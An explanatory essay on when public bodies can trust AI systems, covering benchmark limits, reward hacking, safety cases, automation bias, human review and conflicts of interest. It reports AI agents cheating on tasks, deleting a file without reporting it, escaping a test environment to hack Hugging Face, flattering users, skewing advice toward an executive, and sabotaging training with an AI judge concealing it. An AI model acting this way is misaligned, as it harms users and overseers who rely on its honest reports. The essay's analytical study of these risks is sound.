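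According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, an earlier round in October used 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The score was the share of checklist items the work satisfied, and 100 percent meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that a score of 65 percent does not mean a model is two-thirds of the way to automating the task, since it may have satisfied the easier items. They would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if a person had submitted it.

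In one of the errors, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length in a pilot experiment so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models under study. The same kind of mistake would be alarming in a control room, where a flood system might treat a broken gauge as evidence that the water is falling.

Epoch is one small organisation with demanding standards, and the results are not all bad for the machines. Hong and colleagues dropped one chart-making task from the October round because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. In November two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, and benchmarks contain mostly the former because they are easier to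 grade. (Benchmarks of moral reasoning face the further problem that people dispute the right answers.)

The benchmarks vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed eight of them in October, it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Officials who receive a score from a vendor should therefore ask who has examined the test.

### Cheating

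A system can also earn a good score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, may tamper with the program that grades it or reach the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent whose job was to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

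The example comes from a test by Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, which put agents through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeated each variant five times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the average share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
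| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures are more credible than a developer's own because Gray Swan does not sell the models it tests and keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. The spread between models matters more than the exact values, since 25 scenarios are a small sample of what agents do. An agency that ran an agent 1,000 times on tasks like these would expect about 8 cases of cheating from the best model and more than 600 from the worst. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least but trailed by 17 points on Epoch's tasks, so an agency that chose on either measure alone could easily end up with a model that does poorly on the other.

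It is less clear how far the results carry over to crises. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Some evidence supports that view. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It also mentions a July 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

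Models may behave differently in tests than in use, and asking them about their behavior is a poor safeguard. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain has required one for each offshore oil platform since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988 killed 167 people. Nuclear and railway engineers write them too, and AI researchers have begun to adapt the method.

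The argument starts from a single claim. The river authority might claim that letting the system order evacuations in one valley this winter, unless an official vetoes them within ten minutes, will do no more harm than leaving the decision to the present team. That is true only if several narrower claims are true: the forecasts are accurate in floods up to a stated size, the system notices when a gauge has failed, the duty officer can judge an order in ten minutes at night, and residents can get out by the roads the order names.

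Test scores are relevant to the claims about the forecasts and the gauges, but not to those about the duty officer, which need evidence from drills. Setting out the claims this way makes it easy to see which have no support.

It also eases the problem of the 3,000 crises. Engineers can't observe thousands of real floods, but they can simulate thousands of gauge failures and compare forecasts with river levels every day. They must then show that the parts work together. Suppose the system orders a dangerous evacuation in 1 percent of floods and the officer fails to stop 5 percent of those orders. If these failures are independent, a dangerous order goes out in 1 flood in 2,000. But a storm that knocks out the gauges may also cut the line the officer needs to send a veto. If the line were down every time the system gave a dangerous order, one would go out in 1 flood in 100.

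A safety case can also be worthless. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had one when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as paperwork rather than a search for faults, because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years was safe anyway. A public body therefore needs someone independent to challenge the argument in a safety case before it accepts the conclusion.

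### Goals, responsibility and reasons

Better testing gives people better evidence about whether to rely on an AI system, but it does not settle whose goals the system serves. A flood-response system could score perfectly at keeping insured losses low while doing nothing for people without insurance, and the testers would notice only if they measured something else. A low failure rate also does not settle who must explain a failure to the people it harmed, or who will compensate them.

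A model's reasons matter even when its predictions are highly accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. The rule was accurate as a prediction, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have sent away some of the patients in most danger. The researchers found the problem because they could read that model's rules. They decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned the same rule, and others like it, without anyone being able to tell.

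A reliabilist can correctly reply that the tests covered only predicting deaths under existing care, which is a different process from deciding who gets care. But the hospital's accuracy figures would have looked the same whether or not the model was suited to deciding who gets care. Somebody had to see the model's reasons to realise that the figures did not apply to that decision.

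## Why people trust AI without good grounds, especially under stress

Most people who use an AI system never see a safety case or a test result. They judge it by what they notice while using it, such as how well its answers read and how much time it saves. Trust based on these impressions would stay the same if the system got worse at its task, so it is unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' standard, even when the system is good.

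### How convenience turns into trust

People who don't know a subject usually hesitate or become vague, so listeners learn to treat fluent speech as a sign of knowledge. This sign is useless with language models, which write just as smoothly when they are wrong. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of Bard, an early Google chatbot, which stated that the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, had taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers had taken one in 2004, but readers could not have detected the error from Bard's wording. Many chatbots now link to web pages, but this helps only users who open the links.

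Saved effort has a similar effect. In a 2026 survey of 38,375 American adults, a third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, *AI and Time at Work*, 2026). Carefully checking the AI's answers would use up some of that time. Frequent users also spend less time searching for information (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026), and searching is how people come across sources that disagree.

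Use then becomes a habit. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily. In organisations that have adopted AI, employees whose managers actively support it are 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. A manager's encouragement is not evidence that the system is accurate, and only 26 percent of employees say their organisation has communicated a clear plan for using AI.

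People can come to rely on AI without checking it even if they don't think well of it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of US adults use chatbots and six in ten read the AI summaries above search results, yet four in ten expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do and are more pessimistic about it. Since people's opinion of AI is a poor guide to whether they over-rely on a system, an official who wants to know should find out how often they check it.

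People who use AI don't seem to check its answers much. National Law Review's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* reports a survey in which 17.4 percent of AI users, and only 14 percent of daily users, said they always verify what AI tells them. Fewer than half check the sources the AI cites. Most of those who verify use Google, where the first thing they see may be another AI summary. The figures come from a commercial press release, and because they are self-reported, they probably overstate how much people check.

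People who rarely check an AI system's answers rarely see it fail. Suppose a system gets 4 percent of its answers wrong, and a user checks one answer in 20. On average, the user finds one error in every 500 answers. At ten answers a day, that takes 50 working days, during which the system gives about 20 wrong answers. If the user takes the weeks without finding an error as proof of reliability and starts to check only one answer in 50, finding the next error will take about 125 working days.

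### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss problems it doesn't flag. A duty officer with this bias might send buses to the wrong district because the system named it, or overlook a rising stream because no alarm has sounded. The second mistake is harder to notice because there is no output to question.

Expertise reduces unwarranted trust in AI but doesn't eliminate it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

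### Three experiments with simulated danger

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known test of how people treat a machine in an emergency, a mock fire that Paul Robinette and colleagues staged that year. Volunteers followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteers sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the signposted doorway everyone had used to come in.

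All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it fail minutes earlier. That half was only 13 people, but if fewer than 79 percent of people in their position were inclined to follow, the chance of all 13 doing so would be below 5 percent. In smaller follow-up trials, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, the experimenters told some people that the robot had broken down. Only mistakes during the emergency itself made people doubt it, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

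*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) examined trust in AI when people judge evidence rather than follow directions. Its 558 participants flew a simulated armed drone over 12 sites. At each site, they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. After they answered, a robot gave its own opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had described itself as fallible, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

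When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory changed their identification 58 percent of the time, and the 423 people online did so 67 percent of the time. Accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. When the robot agreed, almost everyone kept their answer and felt surer of it, although the agreement was just as random. A human-like face and voice made little difference, since people online changed their answer 68 percent of the time when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65 percent of the time when a box that displayed text did.

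It's less clear that giving way was foolish. The task was hard, nobody told participants whether they had been right, and a machine built to read images might well beat a person's memory of a glimpse. The participants did have one clue. If a person is right with probability *p* and the robot with probability *q*, independently, they agree with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would have agreed with the laboratory participants in about 68 percent of cases. A robot that agrees only half the time with someone who does better than chance must be guessing. Over 12 trials, however, the two robots would differ by only about two agreements, eight versus six, which few people would notice. The participants had almost no evidence about whether the robot was reliable, yet they deferred to it in most disagreements.

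The newest experiment again simulated a fire and added a shooting. Researchers at the University of California, Merced, where Holbrook also works, published it in *Computers in Human Behavior*. According to 홍 (2026), in *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, about 300 students put on virtual-reality headsets and entered a detailed copy of a real laboratory. In the fire scenario, they smelled smoke from a device around the neck and felt warmth from a heater. In the shooting scenario, they heard screams and breaking glass. A robot that had already lost its way twice and admitted its mistakes then announced an emergency and told the students to follow it. Fifty-nine percent followed it past a safe exit or hiding place, towards the flames or the shots.

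Appearance mattered more here than in the drone task, since 69 percent followed a humanoid robot and 49 percent followed a machine that didn't look human. Students who liked robots were also more likely to follow. When the robot lost power and stopped guiding them, every student fled to safety or hid. They could find a way out without help, so following the robot left them worse off than having no guidance.

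### What staged emergencies cannot show

None of these people was in danger, and most probably knew it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations for the 2016 result: the volunteers may have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought the experiment required it. Students who follow a university's robot down a university corridor may also be trusting the university to keep them safe. Real fear might make people follow a guide more closely, or it might make them run for the nearest door.

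Running an evacuation experiment in virtual reality seems to change the results little. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical robot-guided evacuation in virtual reality and found that people's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched those in the physical version. But the physical evacuation was also staged, so people may still behave differently in a real fire.

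Headlines about these experiments overstate the evidence that stress itself increases over-reliance. Holbrook and colleagues concede that their drone task was not particularly stressful, and they had no calmer group for comparison. The Georgia Tech researchers could compare their results with earlier simulations that lacked a realistic emergency, in which people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes, but those simulations also differed in other ways.

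The drone experiments provide better evidence for an indirect route, through uncertainty. Participants who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept their answer. Emergencies make people unsure of what they have seen and leave them little time to find out more. That alone could make them rely on a machine, regardless of any effect of fear.

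### Rejecting a system after one error

People also make the opposite mistake of distrusting a model that outperforms a human. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named this algorithm aversion in 2015, after experiments in which people could bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Those who had seen the model make errors were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster.

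A single error is weak evidence that a system is unreliable. A system that errs in 2 percent of its decisions has a 64 percent chance of making at least one mistake in its first 50. If a town's flood-warning system misses 2 floods in 100 and the town's staff miss 5, a council that goes back to relying on staff after the system's first miss will miss three more floods in every 100.

Lifelike design may make people react more strongly to a robot's mistakes. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) reports that people grow more suspicious of a humanoid robot that errs, especially if it is an expressive conversation partner. Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* attributes this to people seeing the error more as bad manners than as a technical fault. But Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which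 people trusted a robot that reacted emotionally to its own mistake more than a neutral robot that made none.

People can be averse to algorithms in one situation and over-rely on them in another. Dietvorst's participants saw the model's errors and had time to consider alternatives. The drone pilots never learned who had been right, and the people in the smoke had to choose immediately. In each case, trust depended on which errors people could see and what else they could do at that moment, and little on the system's actual error rate.

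### How much human review catches

Public bodies often promise that a person will review what an AI system recommends. The value of that promise depends on how the reviewer behaves. If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong outputs but also overrule a share *f* of the right ones, the share of final decisions that are wrong is

$$e(1-c)+(1-e)f.$$

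If a system errs in 2 percent of cases, and its reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors and never overrule a correct output, 0.4 percent of final decisions are wrong. If stress cuts the catch rate to 20 percent, 1.6 percent are wrong, which means 160 errors in 10,000 decisions instead of 40. To get back to 40 without better reviewing, the developer would have to cut the system's error rate to 0.5 percent.

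A catch rate of 20 percent is plausible. To catch a wrong recommendation, a drone pilot had to identify the target correctly and then keep that answer when the AI disagreed. Multiplying the average rates for these two steps gives 0.72 × 0.42, or about 30 percent, in the laboratory, and 0.65 × 0.33, or about 21 percent, online. Trained reviewers with an easier task should do better, but the radiologists' results suggest they would still miss many errors.

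Suspicious reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch 80 percent of the AI's errors but wrongly overrule 1 percent of its correct outputs, 1.38 percent of decisions end up wrong, nearly as many as with the stressed reviewers. If they wrongly overrule more than 1.63 percent, the authority would do better with no reviewers. UC Merced's *Study* (2024) quotes Holbrook's advice to have "a healthy skepticism about AI", which is sensible for people who defer too readily. But general doubt raises both *c* and *f*, and when 98 percent of outputs are correct, a small rise in *f* adds many wrong decisions.

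Making AI more accurate can also make human reviewers worse at catching its errors. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for a target missed it 7 percent of the time when half the images contained one, but 30 percent of the time when only one image in a hundred did. AI errors may also be easier to miss once they become rare, and reviewers who seldom do the task themselves may lose the skill to judge it. If a system's error rate halves from 2 to 1 percent while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 80 to 60 percent, uncaught errors still affect 0.4 percent of its outputs.

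### What reduces over-reliance

One remedy, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they see the machine's answer. A reviewer might have to write down a judgement first, or see the AI's advice only on request. Holbrook and colleagues recommend studying cognitive forcing for life-or-death decisions, and cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced over-reliance on AI in planning healthy meals. However, the drone pilots had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and they still gave way most of the time. Deciding first may help people who have good grounds for their answer, but it did little for people who were unsure.

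Showing people a machine's uncertainty has mixed effects on their trust. In an experiment Sunnie Kim and colleagues published in 2024, people answered medical questions with help from an AI system. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. In a small field study of a robot on a city street, *Peek into the \`White-Box'* (2025), ten participants said they trusted the robot more after seeing its uncertainty, partly because they thought it was improving. Admitting doubt can seem honest and so raise trust, even when it should lower it.

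Another experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A flood system that shows its gauge readings therefore protects an officer from its errors better than one that adds a persuasive paragraph.

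These experiments gave people time to think, which control room staff may not have. A method from airport security carries over more easily. Screening software inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. An authority could likewise plant known errors among its AI system's recommendations to measure how many its staff catch. It should do this during drills with alarms and deadlines as well as during quiet periods, because the volunteers at Georgia Tech who watched the robot fail in a calm corridor followed it anyway once there was smoke.

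## Whose interests the system serves

Reviewers check a system's output against a goal that somebody has set. If that goal suits the developer or the agency better than the people affected, those people will lose out even if reviewers catch every error.

On Russell Hardin's self-interest account of trust, I trust you when I think you have your own reasons to take my interests into account, usually because you want our relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest, because your interest contains part of mine. One of his illustrations comes from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A lieutenant colonel secretly lends army funds to a merchant, Trifonov, who trades with the money and, as long as he expects another loan, always returns it with a gift. When the colonel is about to lose his command and asks for the last loan back, Trifonov denies ever having received any money.

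A supplier of flood software may face a similar choice. Suppose it could save €2 million by skipping tests for rare floods. Its contract earns it €1 million a year for five more years, and there is a 30 percent chance that the authority would find out and cancel at once. The expected loss is 0.3 × €5 million = €1.5 million, so skipping the tests pays. If the supplier expected to keep the contract for ten years, or if inspections raised the chance of discovery to 50 percent, running the tests would be more profitable.

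### Where interests part along the chain

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, apply a similar test to AI. Users have good reason to trust an assistant only if it is competent and fits their values and interests, and this requires developers with the skill and the motives to make it so. Developers do have a reason to please users, who might otherwise leave, but profit can pull the other way. A user may think of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit them, when its design favours hotels and airlines that have paid for access. Users can seldom tell, because they don't know what the system optimises for. (The paper's authors work for Google, which earns most of its money from advertising.)

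Public decisions involve more parties. The developer of a flood system wants the river authority to renew the contract. The authority wants to protect residents, but its managers also want to avoid blame. The duty officer who uses the system wants orders that are easy to defend afterwards. The residents want to be warned in time and not to leave home for nothing, but they didn't choose the system and don't pay the developer directly.

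Hardin's condition can hold at every step of this chain and still fail for some of the people the system affects. The developer has reason to please the authority, and the authority has reason to please its voters. But a system that protects those voters by sending the water downstream harms people in the next district, and nobody in the chain has a reason to consider their interests.

A model may also favour one person in an organisation over the organisation itself. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight frontier models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money now and pay off later. The models skewed their recommendations to suit the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, even at the company's expense, and often presented this advice as objective business advice. If models do this in real organisations, a model might advise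 a flood authority's director who retires in two years against raising a dyke that takes ten years to pay for itself.

### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising gives the company behind a chatbot a second set of customers, whose interests may conflict with the user's. Google brought ads to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers so far on ChatGPT, which 1.2 billion people use each week.

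OpenAI states that it labels ads clearly, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not let them influence those answers. However, the conversation influences the ads. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI uses a language model to infer what the user wants over several turns of conversation, then runs an auction among advertisers.

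Even if the separation is complete, a company that sells ads has a reason to keep people talking. According to Frontier Voices, an anonymous website, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has argued to state legislators that this business model encourages companies to build chatbots that flatter users and make them dependent. Her argument is convenient, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but plausible.

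Experiments suggest what could happen if a company dropped the separation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models, and Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the work with twelve, including two of the original 23. In one experiment, hidden instructions told the model that it worked for a flight-booking site with sponsorship deals. A user flying to Mumbai could choose a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one, on a similar schedule, for $500 to $700. Most of the models in the original study recommended the sponsored flight. In the repeat, ten models with downloadable weights did so in 46.9 percent of trials on average, with rates from 17 to 81 percent. At the midpoint prices, travellers who followed those recommendations would pay about $350 extra on average.

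In another experiment, each model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the other ten did so in 95.8 percent of 1,000 trials. These figures come from a keyword search that would also count a warning against a lender, but a manual check suggested such cases were rare.

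Maier and colleagues found that travellers could protect themselves simply by asking for a neutral comparison table first, which cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9 to 1.0 percent among the ten models and from 53 percent to zero among the two from OpenAI. They do not expect comparison shopping to protect the distressed borrower in the same way.

The OpenAI models in the repeat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are old, and the researchers wrote the hidden instructions themselves. The results therefore show how readily models follow instructions from whoever writes them, not that ChatGPT breaks OpenAI's rules. Steering doesn't always leave people worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people. Participants chose sponsored e-books much more often when a chatbot promoted them than when a search page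 displayed them. But when the researchers offered participants a dollar in place of the book, they found no significant evidence that those the chatbot had persuaded valued their books less.

### Training that rewards approval

A chatbot without advertising can still learn to please people instead of serving them. Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

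Raters reward answers they like, which aren't always true. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task to hedged ones, and the reward model learns this preference. The paper cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that models trained in this way adapt their answers to what the user seems to want, even if this means making false claims, a tendency called sycophancy.

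A little arithmetic shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Reward models usually assume that raters prefer answer *A* to answer *B* with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>* are the two answers' rewards. If raters prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one 60 percent of the time, the difference in reward is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. A common training method maximises reward but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a weight *β* on the penalty. At the optimum, training multiplies the original odds of the agreeable answer by

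$$e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}.$$

With *β* = 0.1, that is 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58. A model that gave the agreeable answer 10 percent of the time would then give it about 87 percent of the time. Real training involves many possible answers and may stop well short of the optimum, but it shifts the model toward the wrong answer whenever raters favour it.

*Designing for Doubt* argues that the same reward signal teaches AI agents to continue a task when they should stop. A flood agent might finish an evacuation plan even with half the gauges offline, because raters liked finished plans. When training rewards high scores on automated tests, models can learn to game the score, as the cheating agents in Gray Swan's scenarios did.

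In Hardin's terms, such training gives weight to the user's approval, which matches the user's interest only as far as the user can judge the answer. A cook soon discovers a bad recipe, but someone who asks for moral advice may never learn that the model merely agreed with them. Developers can reduce the problem by paying raters to check facts and by rewarding the model for expressing justified doubt, but checking costs more than asking people which answer they like.

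### Competition and the dispute over Anthropic

Competition can improve a product, but it can also put cautious developers at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to release a model now or test it for three more months. The table shows one developer's profit in billions of dollars.

| | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 10 | 4 |
| Developer releases now | 14 | 8 |

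The developer earns $4 billion more by releasing now, whatever the rival does. If both release now, each earns $8 billion, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had tested. The table leaves out any harm to the public from an untested model.

In November 2026 a public dispute broke out over whether such pressure had changed Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The next day Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including Nobel laureates, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks,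 2026).

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists three charges the Center made against Anthropic. The first is that Anthropic warns that AI systems which build better AI systems could escape human control, yet presents its work on such systems to investors as an advantage. The second is that it weakened its safety policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause development. The third is that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

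In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson, who replied that the company has tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that keeping the dropped commitments made no sense while competitors raced ahead, according to Frontier Voices. In June Anthropic called for the "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

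Kaplan's reason matches the table, in which a developer that tests while its rival releases gives up half its profit, and the public still gets an untested model from the rival. His reason also supports part of the critics' case, because it implies that competition did weaken a safety commitment. This does not show that Anthropic's models are less safe than others, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less than most models in Gray Swan's tests. But a public body that relied on the promise to pause would have lost that protection when Anthropic decided that keeping the promise no longer made sense.

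Anthropic's legal structure offers some protection against pressure from investors. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors. However, the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders backs them. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, so the people who would have to defend an expensive delay would also lose money from it. Other developers face pressure too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the race between developers "a bad thing" and asked for more caution.

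### Control by governments and owners

Governments can decide whom a system serves, or whether it runs at all. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone, as DeBardeleben (2026) recounts in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that users worldwide regained access on 1 July and that the government also limited access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

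A European flood authority that depended on Fable would have lost its system for more than two weeks, no matter how accurate the system was, and the voters it serves had no say in the decision. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) treats the government's power as a risk for investors. That power also gives developers a strong reason to please the government, even when their users abroad would want something else.

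Owners can exert less visible control by changing a model's training or hidden instructions. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2023) asks how a user would know whether a chatbot had slanted its explanation of a political issue towards the company's own position, or towards the party that had given the company the most money. He uses the term "double agents" for systems that seem to work for the user but secretly work for their owners.

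### A decision-maker with nothing to lose

People in responsible jobs also work under conflicting pressures, but their own future depends on what they decide. A dam operator who ignores a warning may lose their job or licence, or go to prison, and knows this while deciding. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that AI systems lack this restraint. Engineers can retrain a model, restrict it or switch it off, but it has no career or reputation to protect. Other people bear the consequences of its decisions, a mismatch DeBardeleben calls accountability asymmetry.

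His main example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the program finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing the check that shows the physics has gone wrong. A scientist who knowingly did this would risk their reputation. The agent may predict the same scientific damage and still do it, because it doesn't have to bear the consequences.

He distinguishes alignment, accountability and liability by what each acts on. Alignment changes a model's behaviour, for instance by training a flood system to report a broken gauge. Accountability influences a person, such as an engineer who knows that hiding the broken gauge could end their career. Liability gives the company that sells or uses the system a reason to prevent harm, because it may have to compensate flooded households. Aligning a model well doesn't make anyone answerable for its decisions, and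 a company can be fully liable even if nothing restrained the model when it acted.

Confusing these ideas can hide who made the important choices. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took about 17,600 actions over several days, and no person directed each step. DeBardeleben objects to descriptions of the agents as having gone rogue, because they were still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, after OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work and its attempt to contain them had failed.

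One could reply that a well-aligned model needs no deterrent. A nurse who would never steal morphine doesn't need the threat of prison. Human staff sometimes cover up mistakes to protect their careers, but a model has no career to protect. DeBardeleben himself doubts that developers should give AI systems something to lose, because a system with a stake in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects.

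The reply would succeed if people could know that a model was well aligned. They can't yet, since models may behave differently in tests than in use. Society deters nurses from stealing for a similar reason, because employers can't tell in advance which of them would steal. Some evidence about models is also discouraging. In simulations by Anthropic, a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge reviewing the record declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. A model may also be aligned with the wrong party. Making a flood system more obedient to an insurer won't help households without insurance. Since deterrence can't work on the model, it has to work on the people who decide what the model may do.

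### When the company cannot pay

Liability is the usual way to make companies care about harm to strangers, but it weakens when the harm exceeds what a company owns. If an accident has probability *p* and causes harm *H*, a company with assets *A* expects to pay at most

$$p\times\min(H,A).$$

A 1 percent chance of $10 billion in harm has an expected cost to society of $100 million. A company with $1 billion in assets would go bankrupt after paying the first billion, so its own expected cost is only $10 million. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Victims and taxpayers bear the other $90 million in expected costs.

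This also distorts decisions about safety. Suppose $20 million of extra testing would halve the chance of the accident. Society would save $50 million in expected harm, so the testing is worth its cost. The company would save only $5 million, so it has no financial reason to pay for the testing. If victims could prove the cause in only half of such accidents, the company would save just $2.5 million.

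A developer as large as Anthropic, with a market value of about $1 trillion, could probably pay for $10 billion of harm. But public agencies may buy from a small supplier that builds its product on a large developer's model. If the contracts leave the supplier liable, the developer has less reason to be careful.

### What could bring interests back together

A law could require the supplier to buy insurance for the full $10 billion. A fair premium, excluding the insurer's costs and profit, would be $100 million, which the supplier would pay before any accident. If the insurer halved the premium for suppliers that did the extra testing, the supplier would spend $20 million on testing to save $50 million on the premium.

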